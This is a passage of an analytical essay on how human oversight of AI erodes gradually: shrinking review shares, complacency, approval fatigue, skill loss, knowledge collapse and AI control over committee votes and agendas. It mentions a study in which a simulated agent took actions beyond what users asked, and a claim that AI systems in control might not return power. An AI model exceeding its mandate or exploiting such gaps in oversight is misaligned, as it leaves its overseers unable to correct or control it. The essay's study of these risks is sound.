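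This changed what engineers and managers asked about a burned ring, from why it had burned at all to whether the burn was within the range that tests and earlier flights had shown to be safe. Damage became more common in 1984, and each time they reported the problem, reviewed it, accepted the risk and launched. After a cold launch in January 1985, they found that hot gas had blown past a main ring. After a flight that April, they found that a main ring had failed and that its backup had burned too. Every safe landing added to the evidence that the shuttle could tolerate such damage.

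The evening before the *Challenger* launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching because the forecast was much colder than for any earlier flight. NASA managers challenged their data, which were patchy. Gas had also leaked past one of the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints on a warm day, which weakened the case that cold was to blame. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. Five years earlier, a burned O-ring would have been reason enough to worry, but by 1986 the engineers had to prove that cold made a familiar problem dangerous, and they couldn't do that with the data they had.

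The people involved were paying attention. They inspected the rings, wrote reports and held meetings, and in July 1985 a Thiokol engineer, Roger Boisjoly, warned in writing that the joint could cause a catastrophe. Vaughan's case therefore resembles Alice's more than the frog's, because the engineers and managers saw every step and judged it against the one before.

It is still only one case, and people study it because it ended in disaster. Organisations often accept small departures from their standards, usually without harm, and those cases get far less attention. NASA has had at least one other disaster of this kind. The shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003 after foam from its fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch, and investigators found that NASA had grown used to foam strikes in much the same way.

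### Forty small cuts

Suppose an AI system drafts the decision letters in a benefits office and staff check every one. The system does well, so the manager cuts the share of letters that staff check by 5%. Some months later it is still doing well, and the manager cuts the remaining share by another 5%. After forty such cuts, one each quarter for ten years, staff check about 13% of the letters (0.95^40 ≈ 0.13).

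Each manager who approves a cut compares the new share with the previous one and sees a small change. The cuts also shrink, from five letters in every hundred for the first to less than one for the fortieth. If anything, the later cuts look easier to approve than the early ones.

The staff may notice even less than the managers. Suppose the office starts with 1,000 letters a week and the number grows by a little over 5% between one decision and the next.

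| Decisions taken | Share checked | Letters a week | Letters checked a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 60% | 1,670 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 36% | 2,790 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 21% | 4,660 | 1,000 |
| 40 | 13% | 7,780 | 1,000 |

The same people check the same number of letters every week for those ten years. If asked whether oversight had weakened, they could truthfully say they were as busy as ever. The example also assumes that they check each letter as carefully at the end as at the beginning, though in practice they would probably become less careful.

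An 87% cut in checking isn't automatically a mistake. If the system has become much more reliable, checking about one letter in eight may be enough, just as a factory tests a sample of what it makes. But nobody decided that 13% was enough. Each of the forty decisions was only that 5% less checking than before would be fine. If the office would have approved a single cut from 100% to 13% on the same evidence, the gradual route did no harm. If it would have refused, the small cuts led to a result that none of its managers would have chosen.

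### Where a society differs from Alice

Good advice could save Alice, because she receives all the money and feels all the pain. It would help a society less, because a firm that cuts back on checks keeps the savings while most of the loss of human influence falls on other people. A closer comparison is the philosopher Derek Parfit's story of the Harmless Torturers, which Sanchez (2014) quotes in *Harrassment, Racism, & “Harmless Torturers”*. A thousand torturers each press a button that very slightly raises the current on each of a thousand victims. The victims suffer severe pain, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Kagan (2011) describes the general problem: an act has bad results if enough people do it, yet it seems to make no difference whether any one person does. If Voorhoeve and Binmore persuade one torturer to stop, almost nothing will change, and in a market a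 firm that stops alone may also lose its customers.

Alice is alone with her dial, but a society has the advantage that its members don't all share the same baseline. An auditor, a court or a new employee may be shocked by an office that checks 13% of its letters. This only helps if that person has enough authority to change something. Boisjoly was alarmed about the O-rings months before the launch but could not stop it.

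Some of the real steps are also much more conspicuous than a turn of the dial. A mass layoff or a serious failure gives people an occasion to ask how much has already changed. The cold forecast for the *Challenger* launch did this, and it prompted the most determined attempt to stop a flight. The attempt failed because the people who had to be persuaded still judged the cold against everything they had already accepted. So a conspicuous step makes resistance more likely, but whether that resistance succeeds may depend on how much people have already normalised.

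Alice has tried the high settings in advance, so she knows more about her future than any society knows about its own. Voorhoeve and Binmore's method relies on that experience, because she can't put a value on setting 749 without some idea of what it is like. Nobody has lived in a society that has handed most of its decisions to AI systems. People can compare the present with a much earlier time, such as the year before their office began using AI, but they can only guess what later stages would be like.

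Institutions can, however, set a stopping point in advance and have someone else enforce it. A rule that staff must check at least half of all letters would have stopped the benefits office at the fourteenth cut. Tenenbaum and Raffman could fairly object that 49% is as acceptable as 50%, and that a rational person can stop in time without choosing the exact point beforehand. That may be true of one person with a good memory, but the benefits office might have six managers in ten years, each of whom takes the share they inherit as normal. An arbitrary limit is more useful to them than permission to stop, which none of them feels any need to use.

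A limit works only if people keep to it. After the O-ring damage of April 1985, NASA put a formal constraint on further launches. Its managers then waived it before every flight, up to and including *Challenger*'s last.

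## How checking AI systems turns into routine approval

The benefits office staff would probably become less careful, as well as checking a smaller share of the letters. When a system does well, the people who check it relax and find fewer errors, and the low number of errors then looks like a reason to check even less. One of the 12 regular AI users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) described relaxing in this way: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

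The loop depends on an ambiguity in the number of errors that people find:

errors found = actions × error rate × catch rate

The catch rate is the share of errors that somebody notices. If an office checking an AI system's letters finds half as many errors as last year in the same number of letters, the system may have become twice as reliable, or the staff's catch rate may have halved. Managers can tell which only if someone looks for the errors that the staff missed, for instance by rechecking a sample, and nobody has much reason to pay for that while the number of errors found is falling.

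This is worse than the forty small cuts, where each manager could judge a cut on good evidence. Here the evidence gets weaker as the cuts go on, because nobody finds the errors that would be reasons not to cut.

### Why people miss what they are checking for

Psychologists have studied how people supervise automated systems for decades, and they distinguish two kinds of failure. Automation complacency is poor monitoring of a system that usually works. Automation bias is a tendency to follow a system's advice without looking for other evidence. Researchers mostly treated the two separately until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and explained them together in terms of attention. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the other tasks compete with monitoring for their attention.

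The difference is clearest when a reliable system fails for the first time. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, compares two kinds of failure. A system can give wrong advice, which people may follow out of automation bias, or give no advice when it should, which people may overlook out of complacency. A benefits officer could make both mistakes by signing a refusal that the system got wrong and missing an urgent case that it never flagged.

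People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures of overlapping objects, similar to luggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one. When only one picture in a hundred did, they missed 30% and were much quicker to decide that a picture contained nothing. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a larger test using a phone game about screening airport baggage. Players caught 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same problem in radiologists and airport security officers,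 so training doesn't remove it.

Researchers still dispute why this happens. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, in some circumstances people get used to pressing "no" and press it too soon. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls on 1,420 screens. After a quarter of the screens, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in how often people missed rare and common targets. The cause matters in practice because people can take back a wrong key press, but not if their mind was wandering and they never saw the target.

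Looking for a T among Ls differs from reviewing a legal letter or a piece of code, where a reviewer can reason about what might be wrong and test it. But reviewing AI output is harder in one way, because errors come in many kinds, and each kind is rarer than errors as a whole. Mitroff, one of the researchers on the baggage game, makes this point about breast screening. Around one mammogram in a hundred shows cancer, but any particular sign of cancer can be ten times rarer. If developers fix an AI system's most common mistakes first, the remaining ones should be rarer and less familiar to reviewers.

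### More reliable, with more missed errors

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter as an office hands over more work.

| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Actions by the AI system | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Error rate | 2% | 0.2% |
| Errors | 20 | 200 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 30% |
| Errors found | 18 | 60 |
| Errors missed | 2 | 140 |
| Errors found per 1,000 actions | 18 | 0.6 |

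People are right to feel that the system has become ten times more reliable. The improvement looks thirtyfold in the office's records, because staff now find 0.6 errors per 1,000 actions, down from 18. But the total number of errors they miss has risen seventyfold.

The seventyfold increase in missed errors is the product of three changes. The number of actions rose 100-fold, errors per action fell to a tenth, and the share of errors that staff miss rose sevenfold, from 10% to 70%. If staff still caught 90% of errors, they would have missed 20, ten times as many as before. The other 120 missed errors come from worse checking.

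The catch rates are invented, but they are close to the 92% and 27% from the baggage game. Wolfe and colleagues found a catch rate of 70% for targets that appeared 1% of the time. That rate would leave 60 missed errors, thirty times as many as at the start.

The later system is still slightly safer for each person it deals with, since staff missed 2 errors per 1,000 actions at the start and 1.4 later. For many uses, that improvement is enough. It is less reassuring where errors build on one another, or where a single error could do great harm. The gain is also much smaller than anyone in the office would guess, because worse checking has cancelled most of the system's tenfold improvement.

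### What people do with AI agents

Most of the field evidence comes from software developers, the first to use AI agents on a large scale. An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as editing files or sending messages, as well as write text. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, who signed up after 19 September 2025. By default the agent asks permission before it acts, but users can switch on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions they did so in over 40%. The average rose gradually, but many individual users could have switched to automatic approval on a single day and kept it on.

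Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often than new users did, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5%. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have moved from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, since someone who approves every action has little need to interrupt. Approving every action may not be very useful anyway. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

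The Decoder read the same data less favourably, as showing that experienced users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Both readings are fair, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but 91% of turns still ran without interruption. Anthropic had its own model sort a sample of the interruptions by reason, and only 32% were people supplying missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% were people who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% were people who already had enough help to carry on alone. A rising interruption rate is therefore only weak evidence that users are catching more mistakes. Anthropic also says experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

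Comparing new and experienced users has a further problem. To reach 750 sessions in the five months between September and publication, a person had to average about five a day. People who did so probably liked and trusted the product more than most from the beginning, so some of the difference between the groups may have existed before they gained any experience with it.

An approval is also weak evidence that anyone has checked. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the person had asked for. One group approved or refused every action themselves, and a second let an AI model decide. A third group set rules in advance (allow, ask or never) for spending money, sending or publishing things, deleting things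 and reading private information.

The group with rules did worst, blocking 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than the group that decided case by case. Reckless rules were not the main reason, since people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then mostly said yes when asked, so 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead had a person's approval. An organisation could truthfully report a human approval for each of those 133 actions. Some people may have been happy with the extra action, since Yan counted anything outside the original request. A single simulated day is also too short to show attention wearing down.

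### Checks that find nothing

After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment that shows in more detail how checking fails. They gave each of 36 people six short programming tasks and a coding agent to help. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied tests in two, and passed those tests despite a hidden defect in the other two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

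People fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 65 of the 71, they did something beyond the required test, but often it was the wrong check. In 23 tasks they made only a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own work. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Even many sensible tests would miss that defect unless one of them included a refund. In five other tasks, people produced output that exposed the defect but didn't recognise it. Of the 43 attempts that left a defect in place, 34 ended with a confidence rating of 4 or 5 out of 5.

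The experiment also bears on the strong claim about felt continuity. When a task with a hidden defect came straight after a visible failure, people fixed the defect in 12 of 24 attempts. When one trouble-free task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. People seem to have become less careful within minutes when nothing went wrong, which would support the strong claim. But the 11 attempts came from only six people, and a simple comparison of defects before and after a visible failure found almost no difference (39% against 40%). Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, which seems about right. The tasks also had no real consequences, and one participant reported making less effort for that reason.

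### A company that doubled its output

Organisations can go through the same change without anyone becoming careless. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before the company merges it into the program.

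The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The total volume grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

These shares understate the change because the volume grew so much. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11% of the old volume to 32% of a volume three times as large. Reviewers were also busier. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

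He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop. They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell by six points, and the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly. They don't treat this as proof that the company had been reviewing too much, though a manager might. The merge rate is a poor measure of quality once review has become more lenient, and people undo a change only if somebody notices that it was bad. Both measures miss outages and code that will be hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall, but the data can't show whether the bugs were old or came from new AI-written code.

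Complacency doesn't explain all of the decline in review. After the company's announcement, pull requests labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same author in the same month, so reviewers weren't treating AI code as trustworthy. They had too much of it to review closely. Late in the period, the company also made an open policy decision to route some changes through AI review and automatic approval. This is a problem for the strong claim, because workload explains the decline at least as well as any feeling of normality does. The two explanations are hard to separate, though, because according to Parasuraman and Manzey, people become complacent exactly when their workload is heavy.

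Studies of open-source projects fit this picture. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments on average than those from people but were merged faster. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people working with AI closed without any explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that human review comments per line of code fell as output grew in leading open-source AI projects. Reviewers can pay more attention to each change they examine while examining a smaller share of the total. Bodkin and colleagues also quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he "barely" looks at raw code anymore.

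### Has the system earned less checking?

Less checking can be the right response to a better system. At Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the number of times people stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. One would expect to see this if the trust were earned. Most actions are also easy to undo. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled from its customers were irreversible, and a bug that is easy to fix later doesn't need an hour of inspection beforehand.

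However, Anthropic used Claude to judge whether Claude had succeeded, so those figures don't provide the independent count of missed errors that is needed. Software is also an unusually favourable case, as Anthropic points out, because people can run a program and see whether it works. They can't test a benefits letter that way to find out whether it wrongly refuses someone. Checking work in law, medicine or finance may take as much expertise as doing it.

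The disagreement is over whether experienced users, who approve more, still catch serious mistakes as often as newcomers. If they do, they have found a more efficient method. The field studies of Claude Code and the software company didn't measure this. In the coding experiment, people who used agents often were no better or worse at fixing hidden defects than people who didn't. That doesn't support the idea that users develop an instinct for when to step in, or the idea that familiarity makes them careless, though 36 people are too few to rule out either. Programming skill did seem to matter, with beginners fixing 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, which suggests that oversight would suffer if people lost that skill by delegating the work.

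### Getting attention back

Feedback on their own mistakes seems to help people check better. Halfway through the coding experiment, participants saw how their first three solutions had done, and afterwards they fixed 51% of hidden defects, up from 28%. Some of the improvement may come from practice. Participants targeted their checks better but didn't check more often, and their confidence barely changed.

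Clearer displays are less promising. In user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that stated a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. An older remedy is to hand the task back to people from time to time, and *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats it as well established that this reduces complacency.

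Organisations can also plant known errors to keep people alert. In experiments on probe trials, planted targets with immediate feedback helped people miss fewer rare targets, but the benefit depended on how often the planted targets were of the same kind. That is a serious limit if nobody knows what the next error will look like. In breast screening, planted cases did no better than having two people read every scan.

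Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors question AI researchers about randomly chosen pieces of their work, to see whether anyone understands it. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, it takes 90. The number of audits *n* solves 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.99, where *p* is the failure rate. For the 0.2% error rate in the worked example, the same formula gives about 2,300 checks, each careful enough to catch any error present. A manager who has watched the error count fall for years would find it hard to justify that many checks.

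## How delegated decisions become hard to take back

An audit that finds errors is useful only if people can then take the work back. Suppose the benefits office learned that its AI system was wrongly refusing hundreds of claims. It would need a manager with the authority to withdraw the system, and enough staff who can still judge claims without it to write nearly 8,000 letters a week. A delegated decision is reversible if people could take it back with the skills, institutions and power they still have. People can easily lose this ability without noticing, because they don't need it until they try to do without the system.

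### Counting who can settle a vote

Power is the easiest of these to put into numbers. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for the US policy research institute RAND, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions. It looks at decisive coalitions, groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would leave it unable to settle the decision. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

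In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members can outvote the other two. There are ten ways to choose three members from five, so the committee has ten minimal coalitions, all of them entirely human at first. Now suppose AI systems replace the members one at a time.

| AI seats | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
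| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

People lose one seat at each step, but they lose most of their all-human coalitions at the first. With two AI seats, people still have a majority, but only one coalition in ten is all human, so all three people must agree to win without an AI vote. If the two AI members are copies of one model and always vote alike, they need to win over only one person. With three AI seats, no all-human coalition is left, and the AI members can outvote both people on any question.

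The third AI seat also affects whether people can take back control of the committee. If the five-member committee chooses its own members by majority, the people on it can vote the AI systems off only while they hold at least three seats. Boudreaux makes the same point about society as a whole in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), arguing that AI systems in control would have to decide to give power back, and might not. Most committees don't choose their own members, though. If a minister appoints them, she can dismiss the AI members however many there are, so the count should be of the people and AI systems who can dismiss her.

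Moon and Boudreaux describe three routes by which people lose collective influence, including human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part in the decision, and AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems join the deciding group. Each replacement in the table does both, but they can happen separately. If the committee shrinks from five people to three because software does the rest of the work, two people can now settle everything, although no AI system has a vote. If the committee instead keeps its five people and adds four AI members, nobody loses a seat, but a majority now takes five of nine votes, and only one of the 126 possible five-member majorities is all human.

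They also identify an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. A committee of five that requires unanimity also has only one minimal coalition, all five members, so this isn't alarming by itself. Whether it is a problem depends on who is in the coalition and whether anyone outside it can change the rules. The number of minimal coalitions reflects who can decide today, so the claim that people could never undo the result needs other support. Boudreaux's other reasons are that people may no longer have the skills, and that removing AI systems from so many decisions would be costly and complex.

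### Options that never reach the committee

The third route, agenda control, leaves people in every seat. Suppose a city has ten possible sites for a new hospital, and an AI system passes the three it rates highest to a committee of five people, who debate them and vote. All ten minimal coalitions are still human, so counting seats would not reveal the change. Boudreaux calls this the subtlest route because the AI system casts no vote and people never learn what it excluded.

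Moon and Boudreaux deal with this by treating agenda control as a separate route, and they want evaluators to measure when AI systems shape which alternatives reach people. Social choice theory also suggests counting pairs of options, because a coalition can be decisive over some pairs and not others. Ten sites make 45 pairs. An all-human committee choosing from a shortlist of three can settle only three of those pairs. The AI system has already settled 21 by keeping one site and dropping the other, and in the remaining 21 it has dropped both. Counting this way requires a record of the rejected sites.

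Whoever sets the agenda may not need to hide anything. Suppose three people choose among four plans by voting on two at a time, with each winner facing the next plan.

| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Ana | A, B, C, D |
| Ben | B, C, D, A |
| Cleo | C, D, A, B |

The committee starts with plan C. Ana and Ben prefer B, so B replaces C. Ana and Cleo prefer A to B, so A replaces B. Ben and Cleo prefer D to A, so the committee ends up with D, although all three prefer C to D. Like Alice with her dial, they took steps that each looked like an improvement. They could avoid this by holding a last vote between D and C, but only if somebody remembers that they started with C.

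Officials have always written shortlists and chairs have always chosen the order of votes, so this kind of influence is not new. A well-designed AI system could even keep a fuller record of what it rejected than any official would. The danger is greatest when nobody asks for that record, or when nobody involved could think of an option the system missed. Boudreaux writes down his own ideas before he consults an AI system, because he expects he would otherwise accept whatever it gives him, but this works only for people who still know enough to have their own ideas.

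### A model of skills that fade

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to model how people lose that knowledge. In their model, human capability (*H*) and the share of work that people delegate (*D*) each run from 0 to 1, and *K* is the AI system's capability.

d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

d*D*/d*t* = γ(*K* − *H*)(1 − *D*)*D* + δ*D*²(1 − *D*)

The first equation gives the change in skill. People learn at a rate α, but only from the work they still do themselves, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. The small constant ε, set at 0.01, lets people with no skill start learning. Skill also fades at a rate β, in proportion to the work people delegate. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI system is better than they are and when others delegate more. The parameters γ and δ set the strength of these two effects, respectively.

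These equations describe a loop. Someone with a skill of 0.8 who works with an AI system at 0.9 has a reason to delegate. She then practises less and gets worse, so the gap grows and she has a stronger reason to delegate. As long as *K* is below 1, the two stable outcomes are full skill with no delegation and no skill with complete delegation. Which one she reaches depends on where she starts and on whether she learns faster than she hands work over.

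Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people over 200 steps for different values of *K*, with the AI system unavailable 5% of the time. Average skill dropped steeply.

| AI capability (*K*) | Average human capability at the end |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

In the simulation, the threshold is about 0.85, and it stays between 0.82 and 0.92 when the settings vary. The equations alone have no cliff there, because the full-skill outcome stays stable until *K* reaches 1. The cliff appears in the simulation because random setbacks push some people into the range where they slide towards dependence.

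They make the fairly modest assumptions that learning takes practice and some existing skill, and that disuse causes forgetting. They also make a stronger assumption, that people who find the AI system better will keep delegating until they have nothing left to delegate. The two outcomes, the sharp drop, and the difficulty of recovering all follow from these assumptions. The basic equations don't allow for a doctor who keeps a tenth of her cases because she enjoys them or because the law requires it.

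When Park and colleagues add required practice, it helps less than they suggest. With *K* at 0.9, doing 20% of tasks without AI raises final capability from 0.159 to 0.305. This is the 92% improvement they report, but people still lose more than two thirds of their skill. To keep just over half of it, they have to do 40% of tasks without AI, which raises final capability to 0.528.

Their claim about recovery also looks too strong. They write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover, and they put the timescale at about 1/(αε), which is 100/α. But if people stop delegating completely, the first equation gives the time to get from no skill to half of full skill as

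∫ d*H* / [α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)] ≈ 4.6/α, with *H* running from 0 to 0.5

This is about twenty times shorter because each bit of recovered skill speeds up learning the next. Their own test is consistent with this, since a 25-fold increase in ε shortened recovery only 2.8-fold.

How many years recovery takes depends on α, which Park and colleagues estimate at 0.013 from national school test scores. If that is a rate per year, recovering half of a lost skill would take about 350 years. But children start with hardly any mathematics and learn a good deal of it in ten years, so 0.013 can't be the speed at which people learn from a competent teacher. Recovery would be harder in a society with no competent teachers left. Park and colleagues partly allow for this by giving ε a higher value where training programmes, documents and apprenticeships survive.

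In the model, people stay dependent mainly because the AI system is still available. If it comes back while they are relearning, they start delegating again because it is better than they are.

### How much skill do people actually lose?

Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate β from earlier research on four kinds of work.

| Work | Observation | β |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 17% lower exam scores after four sessions with GPT-4 | 0.047 a session |
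| Colonoscopy | 21% fall in detection rate after 12 weeks with AI | 0.02 a week |
| Finding one's way | About 30% decline over 36 months of GPS use | 0.01 a month |
| Flying | 38% of pilots failed awareness tasks after about 240 months with autopilots | 0.002 a month |

The formula is β = −ln(1 − decline) ÷ time. For colonoscopy, −ln(0.79) ÷ 12 is about 0.02. As Park and colleagues acknowledge, any decline would fit perfectly because there is only one observation and one unknown.

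The four observations also measure different things. The students scored 17% lower than others who had worked without AI, so they may have learned less rather than forgotten anything. Park and colleagues treat a 38% failure rate among pilots as roughly a 38% fall in average skill, which is a different quantity. They derived the GPS figure from a correlation between GPS use and spatial memory. Disuse probably does wear skills away in all these areas, but these figures are weak evidence for the exact rates.

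The colonoscopy study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), is the most striking of the four because the doctors were experienced. It followed 19 endoscopists, who examine the bowel with a camera, after their clinics introduced an AI system that points out possible growths. About three months later, when working without the system, they found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in about 22% of examinations, down from about 28% before the clinics introduced it. Patients can die from missed adenomas, so a fall of this size would be serious if the AI system caused it.

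The study can't establish that. It compared examinations before and after the change, and nobody assigned doctors at random to work with or without AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have been busier. The study was also small, with only nineteen doctors. Even if AI did cause the fall, doctors who had grown used to prompts could have become less attentive rather than less skilled. Attention might come back within days, whereas lost skill would take longer, so researchers would have to keep observing the doctors after taking the AI system away to tell which had happened.

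How people use AI also seems to matter. In the same research on school mathematics, students who got hints from GPT-4 instead of answers did no worse than those without AI. Airline pilots mostly kept their hand-flying skills, which they still used a little, but lost more of their skill at the thinking that autopilots had fully taken over.

Park and colleagues also fitted the model to 102 data points on mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With three parameters, it accounted for about 95% of the variation. Two simpler curves fitted slightly better, but they needed 16 and 30 parameters. The test's weakness is that it used internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation. Internet adoption rose almost everywhere, while curricula, school populations and, near the end, the pandemic also changed the scores. Park and colleagues accept that the fit can't establish a cause. They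 describe the threshold as a hypothesis that follows from their equations, and nobody has observed it. By their measure, which divides AI scores on professional tests by those of human experts, GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023. If the threshold is real, it should become visible in professional skills over the coming years.

### When nobody has to forget anything

A society could lose knowledge even if no individual forgot anything. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), an MIT working paper, separates general knowledge, such as how stocks and bonds work, from knowledge of one's own situation, such as how much risk one can take. People usually acquire both at once. An engineer who tracks down a rare bug fixes her own program, and if she posts the solution on a public forum, she also helps strangers for years.

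Acemoglu and colleagues assume that good decisions need both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation, and that each makes the other more useful. In their model, learning takes effort and adds a little to the general knowledge everyone shares, but people ignore this benefit to others when they decide how hard to work. AI agents in the model give advice about a person's own situation, which replaces the effort of working it out. The MIT Stone Center's summary of the paper, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), adds that general knowledge goes out of date, so people must keep renewing it.

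Under these assumptions, better advice always helps the person who gets it at the time, but can hurt everyone later. If people cut their effort sharply in response to good advice, there can be two stable outcomes, one with plenty of shared knowledge and one with none. As AI becomes more accurate, more starting points can lead to the outcome with no shared knowledge, and above some level of accuracy it becomes the only outcome.

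A much cruder model than theirs shows why. Suppose a community's general knowledge starts at 1 and a fifth of it goes out of date each year. Learning adds back 0.2 a year, but people learn only while the stock is above some minimum, because below it learning brings them too little benefit. If the minimum is 0.5, a community at 0.6 climbs back towards 1, while one at 0.4 falls to zero. Better AI advice raises the minimum, because people who can get good advice free need a stronger reason to learn. If the minimum rises to 0.7, the community at 0.6 also falls to zero, and if it rises above 1, every community does.

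The improvement in advice that causes a community to lose its knowledge may be tiny, raising the minimum from 0.99 to 1.01. Nothing seems to go wrong that year, because the advice is better than ever and nearly all the old knowledge remains. A third of that knowledge is left after five years, and about a tenth after ten. The personal advice becomes useless only then, because people no longer understand enough to apply it. Each generation has decided reasonably how much to learn and has lost no skill it had.

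Welfare therefore peaks when AI advice is moderately accurate. Acemoglu and colleagues consider deliberately making the advice less precise. The policy they derive starts with a temporary moratorium on AI agents, until shared knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent cap on accuracy. It is hard to imagine a regulator ordering medical advice to be worse than it could be, and the patients who got it would have good reason to complain. It would be easier to improve how people pool what they learn, for example through public forums and open archives. In the model, this always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely.

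Whether shared knowledge collapses completely depends on how readily people stop learning. In professions with compulsory training, AI erodes shared knowledge but doesn't eliminate it. Activity on Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer each other's questions, fell as programmers turned to AI tools. This is some evidence for the mechanism, but it doesn't show that programmers as a group know less.

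Acemoglu and colleagues show in an extension that AI systems that produce new knowledge themselves would also prevent a total collapse. This would protect the quality of decisions more than it would protect human influence. A society that gets its useful knowledge mainly from AI systems could make excellent decisions that few people can check or make for themselves, which is close to relative disempowerment.

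### Delegations that people took back

People do sometimes reverse delegation. In 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an AI assistant was doing the work of about 700 customer service agents. The following year it began recruiting people for customer service again, and its chief executive admitted that the pursuit of lower costs had hurt quality. Klarna kept the assistant, so the reversal was only partial. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars after GPS became standard, then resumed in 2015 because of fears that an enemy could interfere with GPS.

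Klarna could reverse course because thousands of people outside the company still knew how to deal with customers. Competition also helped, because the firm thought human staff would serve customers better, although the usual worry is that rivals push firms towards automation. A licensing rule helped the Navy, because trainees at the federal merchant marine academy had kept learning to navigate by the stars for their licence exam. The US aviation regulator is trying to preserve manual flying skills before they are lost, by recommending that pilots fly by hand more often during quiet parts of a flight.

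These cases are encouraging, but in each one a single organisation reversed course while most others had not delegated the same task. If every company had handed customer service to AI long ago, Klarna, like the firm looking for a bookkeeper, would have found few experienced people to hire. It would also have had less reason to try, because customers would no longer have expected to reach a person. Successful reversals today are therefore weak evidence about whether a whole society could reverse course later. They do suggest that it would help to have measures such as rules that keep some people in practice even when nobody currently needs them.

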